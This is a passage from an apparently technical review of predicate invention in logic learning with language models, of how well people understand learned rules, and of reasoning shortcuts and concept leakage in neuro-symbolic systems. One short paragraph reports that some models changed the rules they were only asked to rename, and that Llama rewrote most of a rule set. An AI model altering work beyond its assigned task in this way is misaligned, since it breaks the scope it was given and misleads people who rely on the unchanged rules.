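The condition `C1 \= C2` means that the two cards are different. Without it, the predicate would be true of every hand, because a card has the same rank as itself. Aleph could not add the condition because its vocabulary had no predicate for inequality.

In one run on this task, the model first proposed a predicate for two cards of the same suit. Running the predicate in Prolog showed that it was also true of negative examples. The model's next predicate listed the suit and rank of every card, which made the repeated ranks in the positive examples easy to see.

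Later predicates can build on earlier ones. For "straight" (five ranks in a row), the model defined `has_consecutive_ranks`, which is true if the highest rank is four above the lowest and `has_duplicate_rank` is false. Aces count as 1 in the data, so this definition misses the straight from ten to ace. Aleph learned a second rule to cover that case.

The vocabulary check can miss a gap because the program skips invention as soon as one rule covers one extra positive example, even if the vocabulary cannot express the rest of the concept. In the hospital log, where all 40 visits have the same label, the check would detect that something was missing. But no definition can supply the missing information about the curtain, so the program would correctly fail at step 4 unless the model listed the visits one by one.

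### Results on nine poker concepts

To keep the models from relying on prior knowledge of poker, the researchers disguised the data. A hand became a train, a card a car, a suit a shape and a rank a load number. When asked what the data described, the model consistently identified it as a puzzle about trains. It recognised poker immediately when suit and rank had neutral names such as X₁ and X₂ instead. The paper translates the rules back into poker terms, so the model's own name for `has_duplicate_rank` presumably referred to loads.

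Seven language models each made 45 attempts, five for each of nine concepts ranging from one pair to royal flush. An attempt succeeded only if the final rule was correct.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Aleph alone, cards in fixed positions | 6 of 9 concepts |
| Aleph alone, cards in any order | 0 of 9 concepts |
| with invention, no checks | 58% of trials |
| with invention, model criticises its own proposals | 73% |
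| with invention and Prolog checks (ADVENT) | 80% |
| ADVENT without the pool of earlier predicates | 67% |

All the rows with invention use cards in any order. Aleph's zero is less informative than it looks, because Aleph cannot invent predicates. A comparison with POPPI or Metagol would have been a harder test. The zero also depends on the vocabulary. If the designers had included inequality, a single rule could have defined "one pair" without invention.

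The evidence that the Prolog checks help is stronger, because those rows differ only in the feedback the model gets. Weaker models gained the most, with MiMo-V2-Omni rising from 31% to 93% and DeepSeek-R1 from 51% to 87%. GPT-5-Codex, which already scored 84%, gained little. Self-criticism was less reliable, and it lowered the score of one model, QwQ-32B, from 62% to 49%. A model that is wrong about what its predicate does can repeat the error when it reviews the predicate, but Prolog avoids this by computing the result.

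The pool helped most with concepts that combine earlier ones. Success on "straight flush" rose from 63% to 94%, because the model could reuse its predicates for "straight" and "flush". On "flush", which requires only that all five cards have the same suit, success fell from 100% to 91%. The researchers suggest that irrelevant predicates in the pool distracted the models. That is plausible, but the drop is only three trials out of 35 and may be due to chance. Success on "one pair" rose by two trials with the pool, even though "one pair" is the first concept in the sequence and the pool should still have been empty. A larger pool could still distract the models, because ADVENT puts the whole pool into every prompt.

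The evaluation uses only one domain, with complete and error-free facts about objects with two attributes each. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Ross King cites the results as evidence that formal checks help, but he calls the claim that language models solve predicate invention "a research programme rather than a completed result". He argues that a new concept becomes scientifically useful only when it shortens the description of observations, supports correct predictions, contributes to explanations and survives experiments. The poker test cannot check most of these conditions, because people had already defined all nine concepts.

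### Newer models without meaningful names

More recent models can learn rules even when the predicates have no meaningful names. *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) keeps Popper's cycle of generating, testing and constraining programs, but uses a language model instead of a logic solver to generate them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each solved all 30 tasks, which came from Popper's own benchmark. They also solved all 30 after every predicate name was replaced with a placeholder such as `p1`, though they needed more rounds, averaging 1.9 to 2.6 instead of 1.4 to 1.7. The original tasks are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Popper also solved all the tasks, and took less time.

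Benterki and colleagues leave predicate invention to future work, but the models did not always keep to the given vocabulary. In one Zendo task, ALBI used inequality, which the task had not declared, and found a solution in 4 rounds, while Popper needed 26. This is convenient in a puzzle, but when a model writes a norm, someone should check which symbols the rule contains, because the declared vocabulary may not list them all.

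When a solution has several rules that might be simplified, ALBI also asks the model to shorten it. In a task about how computer programs use memory, GPT-5.4 Pro shortened a correct rule into an incorrect one. The incorrect rule passed the test because the task had no negative examples to rule out rules that were too general.

### Naming predicates that already exist

A language model can also name predicates that another system has invented. Elisabetta Gentili and co-workers tested this in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (October 2025). They wrote sets of rules about co-authors, families and arithmetic, and replaced some of the predicate names with placeholders. Seven language models each suggested a name for every placeholder three times and then chose the best of their own suggestions. Four of the models then scored all the suggestions, giving 1 for a correct and precise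 name, 0.5 for a correct but too general one, and 0 for a wrong one.

GPT-4o and o3-mini each named 25 of 26 predicates correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash named 21, and Command R+ named 19. Three small models named 14, 14 and 1. Almost every model recognised addition and "greater than", and most recognised "parent". Only Command R+ received credit for "is a divisor of", the hardest predicate. Several models answered "is divisible by", which reverses the arguments (3 is a divisor of 12, but 12 is divisible by 3). The team also marked o3-mini's answer, `divides`, as wrong, although it normally means the same as "is a divisor of".

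Models did worse when a predicate had no definition and they had to guess its meaning from its use. One example was this rule, with the placeholders `g` and `h`:

```
least_common_multiple(X,Y,Z) :-
    g(X,Y,V), greatest_common_divisor(X,Y,W), h(V,W,Z).
```

Here `g` multiplies two numbers and `h` divides one by another. Only GPT-4o and o3-mini identified these operations. The judge models scored `findLeastCommonMultipleIntermediate` highest as a name for `g`. That name describes the predicate's role in this rule, but a reader who saw it in another rule would not learn that it means multiplication. Perceptual predicates have no readable definition either, so names based only on the surrounding rules could have the same fault.

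Fourteen people scored the same suggestions. For every predicate, including multiplication, division and "is a divisor of", they gave a correct name the highest average score. But they were lenient towards some wrong names. For the predicate that means "parent", four of the 14 gave `ancestor` full marks and four gave it half. Half marks are defensible because every parent is an ancestor, but the name would make the rule for `grandparent` read "an ancestor of an ancestor", which also describes a great-grandparent. The judges could compare `ancestor` with `parent`, which they all gave full marks. A reader of a finished rule set sees only one name and may be less likely to notice that it is too broad.

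The method failed on real data, a chemistry dataset used to predict which compounds cause mutations. The team had GPT-4o and o3-mini name 24 predicates from the dataset. Some names were close to the originals, such as `benzene_ring` for "benzene", but the team could not tell whether the names were suitable overall and concluded that a chemist would have to decide. They add that the test was unusually hard because they had hidden nearly all the names at once.

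At least one of the chemistry names is wrong. The original predicate `ring6` is true of six atoms joined in a ring, whatever the type of bond between them. GPT-4o called it `aromatic_hexagonal_bond_pattern`, but aromatic rings, such as benzene, have a special kind of bonding that the definition does not require. o3-mini's name, `six_membered_ring_structure`, was correct.

The team ran most of the tests in early 2025, and today's models would probably do better on the family and arithmetic rules. The only result for a newer model is GPT-5's name for one extra predicate, which is true of two places joined by a road or a one-way street. GPT-5 called it `direct_connection`, which is accurate. The judges gave the same score to `is_connected`, though a reader could easily take that name to include places several roads apart.

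Some models also changed the rules while naming the predicates, and Llama once rewrote most of a rule set. The team then added an instruction not to change the rules. A program could enforce this by replacing the new names with the placeholders and comparing the result with the original rules.

### Wrong names and placeholders

A wrong name can be worse than no name. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) renamed functions and variables without changing what the code did, then had a model choose between a correct description of the code and a description of a different program. In one condition the new names were placeholders, and in another they came from the program that the wrong description belonged to.

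| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 93% | 81% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99% | 99% | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 99% | 76% |

Three of the four models did as well with placeholders as with the original names, but all four did much worse with misleading names. These models are also old. In another test, Shen and colleagues found that misleading names had little effect when the models could work out the answer from nearby code. A short Prolog definition may therefore be safer than a long program, if the model reads the definition and not just the name.

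*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared how well small models and 50 computer science students from an earlier study predicted the output of short programs. The best model scored 64% with meaningless names and 52% with misleading ones, while the students scored 39% and 38%. But the task required tracing the program step by step, and someone reading a list of norms may not check the definitions as carefully.

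In systems like ADVENT, the model reads the names in the pool when it decides which predicates to reuse, so one bad name could affect later tasks.

### A name is a hypothesis about an extension

ADVENT's checks provide evidence that a predicate works, but none of them test whether its name is accurate. Prolog would return the same results if the model had called its predicate `has_matching_suit`, because the logic depends only on using the same symbol throughout.

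Let D be the predicate's extension and W the set of cases to which a reader would apply its name. Choosing the name amounts to the hypothesis that D = W, at least for the cases the rule will meet. The hypothesis can fail in two ways:

- W contains cases that D does not. `ancestor` fails this way as a name for "parent", because it also applies to grandparents.
- D contains cases that W does not. `aromatic_hexagonal_bond_pattern` fails this way as a name for `ring6`, because the definition is also true of rings that are not aromatic.

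If a norm forbids an action whenever the predicate is true, a name that is too broad makes the prohibition look wider than it is, and one that is too narrow hides some of the cases it covers.

ADVENT's rule for "one pair" shows how such an error can pass every check. The name `has_duplicate_rank` matches its definition, but hands with two pairs, three of a kind, a full house or four of a kind also have a duplicate rank, so the rule is wrong about them by the usual meaning of "one pair". The rule makes no errors on the examples because each concept's negative examples are all lower-ranked hands, and no hand ranked below one pair has a duplicate rank. The checks would also have accepted the name `exactly_one_pair` for the same predicate.

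Looking at more cases can expose the mismatch. Of the 2,598,960 possible hands, 1,281,072 have a duplicate rank, and about 14% of those are not "one pair" in the usual sense. A random sample of 20 hands that satisfy the rule has about a 95% chance of including at least one of these. But only about one in 2,050 hands that satisfy the rule is four of a kind, so if that were the only mismatch, a sample of 20 would reveal it about 1% of the time.

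A definition that fits all the available examples can also misclassify new objects. Batzoglou (2026), in *Hypothesis Frontier*, gave models several small worlds of objects, with labels showing which objects fell under a hidden concept, and asked for a formula that picked out exactly those objects. A program checked each formula, repaired some errors and returned the rest to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol found a formula that fitted every training label on 57 of 64 hard problems, but only 21 of those formulas were also right about every object in new worlds. Many of the others were long lists of special cases. Giving one of them a short, natural name would suggest a general concept that the formula does not capture.

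The name has a different role when a vision-language model decides whether a predicate is true. In SkillWrapper, the planning system that learns from failed skills, GPT-5 labels each image using the predicate's description. Changing "the cup is empty" to "the cup contains no liquid" could therefore change the label for an image of a cup full of rice. Which images count as true depends on both the wording and how the model interprets it.

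## Whether people understand rules with invented predicates

Knowing an accurate name for a predicate is neither necessary nor sufficient for correctly applying a rule that contains it. Researchers have therefore tested understanding by asking people to use learned rules on new cases.

### A score for comprehensibility

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three standards for machine learning. A weak learner improves its predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also outputs what it has learned in symbolic form. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would by studying the data alone. ILP systems meet the second standard by design, but only an experiment with people can show that a system meets the third.

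Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) defined a measure for such experiments in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. The comprehensibility C(S, P) of a program P for a population S is the mean accuracy with which people from S use P to classify new cases drawn at random from its domain. They do this "after brief study and without further sight" of the program. The idea comes from school reading tests, in which children read a passage and then answer questions about it. The score depends on the readers, so a program may be comprehensible to programmers but not to nurses.

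The team also calls a predicate symbol *public* for a population if everyone in it already knows the predicate, and *private* otherwise. For most readers `mother` is public and `q2` is private, even if both are true of the same pairs of people. Invented predicates with placeholder names start out private. The team expected readers to understand them by matching them to concepts they already had, as when someone studies the rules for `p1` and realises that it means "parent".

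The score measures whether people can carry out a rule, which they can sometimes do mechanically. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), one participant reached the answer "Type 2" by comparing a sample's alcohol, "vinegar taint" and sulphates with three thresholds in turn, without needing to know what Type 2 was.

### Four family relations

The team's first experiment used programs for grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. The target was always called `p`, and the invented predicate, which means "parent", was always called `p1`. The experiment varied three things:

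- *Names.* Some students saw `father`, `mother` and ordinary first names. Others saw `q1`, `q2` and two-letter codes for the people.
- *Invention.* Each student saw two of the four programs with `p1` and two without it.
- *Order.* Students had to suggest a meaningful name for `p`, and for `p1` if it was there, either before or after the other questions.

This is a 2×2×2 design. For each relation, students answered five questions about whether `p` was true of two given people and two about who stood in the relation to a given person. Despite the words "without further sight", students saw the program again on the page with the first question.

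The participants were 87 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had all passed a course that taught Prolog. Three did not finish, and the team excluded six who answered "don't know" more than half the time, leaving 78.

Scores were higher with public names on all four relations. The estimated gain was 1.55 points out of 7 for grandfather (p = 0.03) and 1.12 for great-grandparent (p = 0.069). Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the names had no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. Only the grandfather result meets that standard, and for that relation the effect of the names depended on whether the program contained `p1`.

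The invented predicate had no general benefit. It should have helped most with great-grandparent, where it shortens the program from 32 literals to 8. On that relation, students scored 1.59 points higher with `p1` (p = 0.09), but only among those who had private names and suggested their own names afterwards. If the students were spread evenly, about ten in that group saw `p1` and ten did not. On ancestor, students with private names did best without `p1`. In an earlier conference paper on the same experiment, *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues concluded that comprehensibility rises as new predicates make a program more compact. The later paper calls this only partially confirmed, which fits the results better.

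The largest differences were between students who named the relation correctly and those who did not. The table gives mean scores out of 7, with the number of students in brackets:

| Relation | Correct name | Wrong name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
| grandfather | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) |
| grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) |
| great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) |
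| ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) |

For every relation, the difference between correct and wrong names was significant (p < 0.001). Ancestor had the lowest scores, perhaps because its definition refers to itself, but it also came last for every student, and they may have been tired by then.

These differences do not show that supplying a good name would improve understanding, because the experiment did not randomly assign which students knew the name. Students who were better at logic or more motivated would have been more likely both to find the name and to answer correctly. Understanding the program may also have led students to the name. The team did vary whether students had to think of a name first, and this made no general difference. A direct test would give half the readers `parent` and the other half `p1`, with the same rules, but here the invented predicate was `p1`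 for everyone. The random assignment of public names is better evidence of cause and effect, but it concerns `mother` and `father`, which were already in the vocabulary.

Some readers seem to find names useful. In a pilot with 16 computer science students, about a third made notes, and some wrote names beside `p` and `p1` before answering, though nobody had asked them to. Because 13 of the 16 answered every question correctly, the pilot cannot show whether the names helped.

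Students can also score fairly high with a wrong concept. Some thought that the grandparent program meant "grandfather". A student who consistently applied that reading would answer five of the seven questions correctly. The student would wrongly deny that Mary is a grandparent of Jo, and would list only one of Bob's two recorded grandparents. Students who gave a wrong name averaged almost the same score, 5.04.

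People can also state a rule correctly and fail to apply it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants saw explanations of an AI's decisions and then predicted new ones. With fully correct explanations, 14 participants stated the AI's rule correctly, and 12 of those predicted at least 80% of its decisions. With less accurate explanations, 17 stated the rule correctly, but only 8 of those reached 80%. The researchers accepted brief answers such as "peaks", so some of the 17 may have understood little of the rule. Asking readers to describe a rule is a poor substitute for testing them on cases.

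### A rule that people could not find

The second experiment tested Michie's third standard. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as chemistry. Participants read lists showing which substances two reactions, `q1` and `q2`, turn into which others. They also saw examples of pairs of substances that were "exothermic" and pairs that were not. Metagol found that a pair is exothermic if two reactions in a row, of either kind, lead from the first substance to the second.

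Of 43 students, 22 first had to find the rule themselves. Thirteen of them tried to write one down, and only one succeeded. The 21 who did not find the rule scored an average of 1.76 out of 7 on new cases. After they saw Metagol's rules, their average rose to 5.24 (p < 0.001). The remaining 21 students saw the rules without attempting the task first and averaged 4.33. The difference between 5.24 and 4.33 was not significant, so practice alone does not explain the improvement.

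*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes this as the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong learning. The size of the gain calls for caution, because random guessing on the five yes-or-no questions alone would give an average of 2.5, so many students without the rules had probably answered "don't know". The result shows that people can use a learned definition even when its predicates have meaningless names, but it does not directly test whether they understand invented predicates, because Metagol's four rules contained none.

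### Explanations that leave people worse off

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021), in *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, found that a correct explanation can do harm. They disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players take turns to occupy nine territories. A player wins by holding all three territories of an island or three with the same resource. An ILP system, MIPlain, learned how to win in one, two or three of the player's own moves. To win in two, the player makes a move after which the invented predicate `win_2_1` is true of the board. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty, and `win_2_1` is true if the player has two pairs and the opponent has none, so that the player threatens to win in two ways. The strategy for three moves has four more invented predicates and also uses `win_2`.

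Participants answered 15 questions about the best move, trained on nine positions, and then answered 15 more. During training, everyone learned which of two moves was right. One group also received explanations, which the researchers had translated from MIPlain's rules into short texts and highlighted boards. The main comparison used 58 online workers with middling initial scores, 29 in each group:

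- For wins in one move, the explanations made no difference.
- For wins in two moves, the group with explanations did better (p = 0.028).
- For wins in three moves, that group's performance fell after the explanations (p = 0.005), leaving it worse off than people who learned alone.

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window" that has two bounds. The first applies to learning the rules, which they assume people do by searching through possible programs, as an ILP system does. They also assume that an explanation is harmful if its program belongs to too large a search space. They calculate the limit with Cropper and colleagues' formula for the number of possible programs, (m · p^(j+1))ⁿ, but set n to the largest number of rules that everyone in the group can understand. They put n at two for the online workers and four for a group of students. With four templates, two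 predicate symbols and at most two literals in a rule's body, the limit is 1,024 programs for the workers and about a million for the students. By their count, the strategy for three moves has seven rules, which gives a search space of about 34 billion programs.

Under the second bound, which concerns using the rules, an explanation can help only if running its program requires a person to keep track of fewer symbols than solving the problem with only the basic rules of the game. Each predicate or variable counts as one symbol, as does each character in a constant. Working out a single move on a nine-place board takes 34 symbols. The learned strategy saves nothing for a win in one move, where it amounts to "make a move that wins", but for a win in two it replaces looking ahead through the opponent's replies with counting pairs.

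The evidence for these exact bounds is weak. The researchers estimated n by counting how many parts of a strategy participants mentioned in their written answers. Those answers came from the same study, so it does not test the estimate independently. They also tried to repeat the comparison with students, but only two suitable students remained in the group without explanations. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, perhaps because many adults already played well. Still, the drop in performance on three-move wins is a good reason to test explanations before relying on them.

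### Named concepts and longer rules

An invented predicate shortens a program but gives the reader another definition to remember. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured this burden with handwritten rules about which meals or medicines suited imaginary aliens. In some versions, a concept was named and defined on its own line, while in others the definition was written out wherever a rule needed it, as it would be after unfolding.

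The 117 participants in this part of the study were faster with the definitions written out, by about 8 seconds in one domain and 13 in the other, although the researchers had expected named concepts to save time. Each additional concept added about 6 seconds, whereas in a related experiment each additional line added only about 1. Accuracy did not differ significantly, but the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed. Each named concept appeared only twice in the rules, and every question required all of them, so the names saved little reading. A predicate like "parent", which replaces eight long rules for great-grandparent, could save much more reading.

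Grouping conditions can also improve accuracy. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, taught people to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti from two explained examples of each. Some explanations grouped values that had the same effect, such as "water or mud" for a flower's habitat. Others left out conditions that were true in every case. Grouping significantly improved accuracy on new cases, and leaving out conditions significantly reduced answering time. Part of the gain from grouping may come from extra information, because someone who reads "water or mud" learns that mud counts even if the example flower grew in water.

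Leaving out conditions is riskier for norms, because a condition that is always true in a log may matter elsewhere. In the hospital log, *daytime* is true on all 40 visits. If the explanation of a daytime-only norm omitted that condition, a reader would think the norm also applied at night.

People sometimes find longer rules more convincing than shorter ones. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) distinguish a rule's plausibility, meaning how readily a person accepts it, from its comprehensibility. They showed online workers pairs of rules that covered similar numbers of cases but differed in length. People tended to prefer the longer rule for poisonous mushrooms (a correlation of 0.37) and for quality of life in cities (0.20). Length made no significant difference for traffic accidents or films. After a test of whether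 participants understood "and", the preference persisted for mushrooms (0.28) but disappeared for cities.

In another test, Fürnkranz and colleagues told participants how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered. Participants favoured rules that were right more often, but the number of films had no significant effect on their choices. Someone reviewing a learned norm might also give too much weight to a rule that was nearly always right but covered very few cases.

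### Explanations written by language models

The earlier studies of learned strategies relied on experts to turn programs into readable explanations. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tested whether language models could do this. An ILP system learned five invented predicates for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit, where the best test point splits the possible faults into two groups of nearly equal size. Language models then explained the programs in plain English and gave the relevant predicates intuitive names. The researchers checked the highest-rated explanations for errors and then chose among them.

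The trial's analysis included 144 people. Forty learned from practice with feedback, 62 also read the models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by an expert. All then chose test points in circuits, in water pipes and in a search through an ordered list. In the planned analysis, the groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

A later analysis included only the 56 people who had done well on their first question. On circuits, those given the expert's explanations did better than those who had practised alone (p = 0.046) and those given the models' explanations (p = 0.038). The researchers suggest that the models wrote too much for such a simple task. That is consistent with the cognitive window, but they had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may write better explanations.

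Ratings by language models did not predict these results. The models rated the generated explanations higher than the handwritten templates from earlier studies, including templates that had helped people learn. A high rating from a model is therefore poor evidence that people will understand a rule.

A single misleading phrase can also affect how people apply a learned concept. In *Explainable Benchmarking through the Lense of Concept Learning* (2025), 41 people used learned concepts to predict which questions a question-answering system would get right. The majority prediction was correct for 16 of 20 questions. But ChatGPT had reworded the relation "manifestation of" as "something that has a type or form", and people then ignored facts that used the original label. The majority score may also overstate how reliable individuals were. If 41 people each had an independent 60% chance of being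 right, their majority would be right about 90% of the time.

### Perceptual predicates and norms

None of these trials tested whether people understand an invented perceptual predicate. The comprehensibility score requires a program for people to study, but a perceptual predicate has only a trained classifier, perhaps with a name and some sample images. Researchers could adapt the score by showing people the name and samples and asking them to predict the classifier's answers on new images.

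The closest study is *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), in which experts and lay people saw the concepts behind a model's decisions and could intervene on them. Participants who intervened rated both their understanding of the explanations and the explanations' consistency lower. The researchers see signs of a possible mismatch between human and machine decision-making. However, the ratings came from a questionnaire, which cannot show whether people knew when the model would detect a concept.

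The trials also did not ask people to judge norms. They asked questions such as "Is `p` true of Mary and Jo?", whose answers follow from the program. Someone who reviews a norm must also decide whether it forbids the right actions, and a person could score 7 out of 7 without considering this. The family and chemistry programs contain no negation, whereas the leap-year program that NOPI learned has an exception to an exception. Students with Prolog training often struggled with `ancestor`, which has no exceptions, so their scores on the simpler family relations are a poor guide to how well hospital staff would follow a norm with several layers of exceptions.

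## Predicates that fit the data but mean something else

A nurse can apply a norm correctly to every case in a log and still be wrong about which property the robot responds to. In the hospital log, staff objected to the 10 visits on which the curtain was closed. Suppose a clinician's trolley was also in the room on exactly those 10 visits, because clinicians bring one whenever they examine a patient. The learner could then adopt either of two norms:

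- Do not enter while the curtain is closed.
- Do not enter while a clinician's trolley is present.

Neither norm makes an error on the 40 visits. A log of 4,000 visits would not distinguish them if clinicians kept to the same routine. The norms diverge once the ward changes where it keeps its trolleys. A robot with the trolley norm will enter during examinations if clinicians leave the trolleys in the corridor, and it will stop delivering supplies if the ward stores them in patients' rooms.

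### Reasoning shortcuts

The ambiguity can remain even if the designer supplies the rule. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that recognise concepts in an image and pass them to a fixed logical rule. The training data include the correct final answers but not the correct concepts. In one example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light still stops whenever it should, so training never corrects it. This is a reasoning shortcut, an assignment of concepts that fits the training data as well as possible but differs from the true one.

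Marconato and colleagues also give a way to count shortcuts. Let g be a combination of true concepts, β the rule, and α a map from the true combination to the one the network reports. The network gets every training answer right if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

Each map α that meets this condition is a shortcut, except the one that leaves everything unchanged.

A pedestrian and a red light can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations. The car may go if neither is present and must stop otherwise. The map α has to leave "neither" unchanged, but it can send each of the other three combinations to any of those three. That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps. One leaves every combination unchanged, and the other 26 are shortcuts. If the training data include no scene with both a pedestrian and a red light, α can send that combination to any of the four,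 and the number of shortcuts rises to 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 − 1 = 35. Adding more scenes of the same kinds would not lower either number.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all large tasks. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes a tool that estimates the number of shortcuts before anyone trains a network.

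A count of zero shortcuts can still be misleading, because it covers only confusions between concepts in the vocabulary. If a designer writes the hospital norm with the single proposition *curtain closed*, each of its two values leads to a different verdict, so the count is zero, but the network could still learn to detect the trolley instead of the curtain.

Predicate invention adds ambiguity because the learner has to find the rule as well as the concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* calls the resulting errors joint reasoning shortcuts and notes that they can vastly outnumber ordinary reasoning shortcuts. In one example, a learner has to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd, but the training data never show an even digit followed by an odd one. The learner could represent even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the right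 answer for every training pair, but gives −1 instead of 1 for an even digit followed by an odd one.

### Which symbols a temporal task can ground

A learner is less likely to confuse two symbols when the task depends on the order of events. As with the pickaxe and the door, swapping A and B doesn't change the reward when the task is "visit A and B in any order", but it does when the task is "A, then B".

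Umili and colleagues built a general test on this idea in their 2024 work on neural reward machines. They call a symbol ungroundable if some map sends it to a different symbol without changing the rewards for any possible sequence. No amount of reward data can rule out such a map. Their algorithm finds all of them:

1. List every map from symbols to symbols. With five symbols there are 5⁵ = 3,125.
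2. For each map, start with all sequences of one symbol. Run each sequence and its translation through the reward machine.
3. Discard the map if the rewards differ at any step.
4. Otherwise, add one more symbol to each sequence in every possible way and test again. Leave out a sequence once it and its translation have both reached nodes that the machine never leaves. Also leave out any added symbol that changes the node in neither version.
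5. Stop when there is nothing left to test, and return the surviving maps.

The omissions in step 4 let the search finish even though sequences can be arbitrarily long. On eight tasks with five symbols, the algorithm took between 0.2 and 1.0 seconds per task. A program that checked every map took between 214 and 668 seconds.

The table shows how many maps, including the correct one, survived for six of the tasks. The last column breaks each number down into the ways to assign the symbols the task uses and the ways to assign the rest.

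| Task | Surviving maps | Used × unused symbols |
|---|---|---|
| visit A and B in any order | 54 | 2 × 27 |
| A, then B | 27 | 1 × 27 |
| visit A, B and C in any order | 24 | 6 × 4 |
| visit A and B, always avoid C | 8 | 2 × 4 |
| visit A and B, always avoid C and D | 8 | 8 × 1 |
| A, then B, always avoid C | 4 | 1 × 4 |

The 27 in the first two rows is there because each of the three unused symbols can stand for any of the three. Fixing the order of A and B halves the total because they can no longer be swapped.

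The task with two forbidden symbols matters most for norms. Swapping A with B and C with D accounts for only four of the maps. The other four merge C and D into one symbol, which works because touching either has the same consequence. A robot trained never to bump into patients or equipment might therefore learn a single predicate for both. Different penalties for the two would prevent this. This task is a counterexample to the claim in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that shortcuts in these tasks only rename concepts and never merge them.

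The algorithm becomes impractical with larger vocabularies, because ten symbols give ten billion maps to list. It also assumes the learner can observe every possible sequence. A real agent observes fewer, so more maps may fit its data.

### Concept leakage

Neural networks usually represent a predicate by a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a network gives *daytime* a value of 0.98 when the curtain is open and 0.93 when it is closed. Both values round to "true", which is correct on all 40 visits, but a second network that uses the exact numbers can pick out the 10 visits with objections. This is concept leakage, in which a learned concept carries information its name does not suggest. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that high accuracy does not rule it out.

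*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy beyond what the true concepts allow. A rule that uses only the three original propositions can be right on at most 30 of the 40 visits, or 75%. If a network that used only its own soft values for those propositions were right on 95% of a large set of similar new visits, the extra 20 percentage points would be leakage. This measure cannot detect leakage when the true concepts are enough for a perfect score.

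*Measuring What Matters* (2026) instead compares how much information the predicted and the true concepts carry. It tests four variants of the concept bottleneck model, a network that predicts concepts from an image and normally uses only those concepts to predict the answer. Both measures in the table are zero if the predictions carry no extra information.

| Model | Extra information about the answer | Extra information about other concepts |
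|---|---|---|
| standard (CBM) | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| concept embedding (CEM) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| probabilistic (ProbCBM) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| energy-based (ECBM) | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number, leaked almost twice as much about the answer as the standard model. The energy-based model had the best score, but it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so its low score is no evidence that its concepts explain its answers. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

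Because of leakage, a person's correction can also make a prediction worse. Suppose the curtain detector gives the opposite reading whenever there is glare on the camera, and another, unnamed value in the network records the glare. The part of the network that predicts objections learns to reverse the curtain reading when there is glare. If a nurse then corrects the reading, the network reverses the corrected value and makes the wrong prediction about the visit.

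Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that such corrections can do arbitrarily large damage. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, a member of the team, had earlier proposed two conditions under which leakage should be harmless. The unnamed values must contain all the information about the answer that the named concepts lack, and the information about each named concept must stay in that concept's own value. They construct cases that meet the second condition exactly and the first as closely as one likes, but where corrections still do great harm.

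An existing remedy trains the model to answer correctly after a person has corrected every concept. A model may have hundreds of concepts, so a person is more likely to correct only some of them, and Verghese and colleagues found that the remedy did not reliably prevent harm in that case. They added a penalty for any increase in error as more concepts are corrected. Training with both methods made harmful corrections much rarer and less severe, without reducing accuracy.

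### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy for reasoning shortcuts is to label the concepts in some training examples. In the worst case, this requires examples of every combination of concepts, or more than a million for 20 true-or-false concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* reviews tests in which labels removed all shortcuts on handwritten digits and two sets of computer-generated images, but not on a driving dataset. None of the four remedies that researchers tried on the driving dataset removed all the shortcuts.

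The choice of examples matters more than their number. Labelling the curtain in all 40 hospital images would not help, because the presence of the trolley would fit the labels equally well. A photograph of a closed curtain with no trolley would distinguish the two, and someone could stage it in an empty room.

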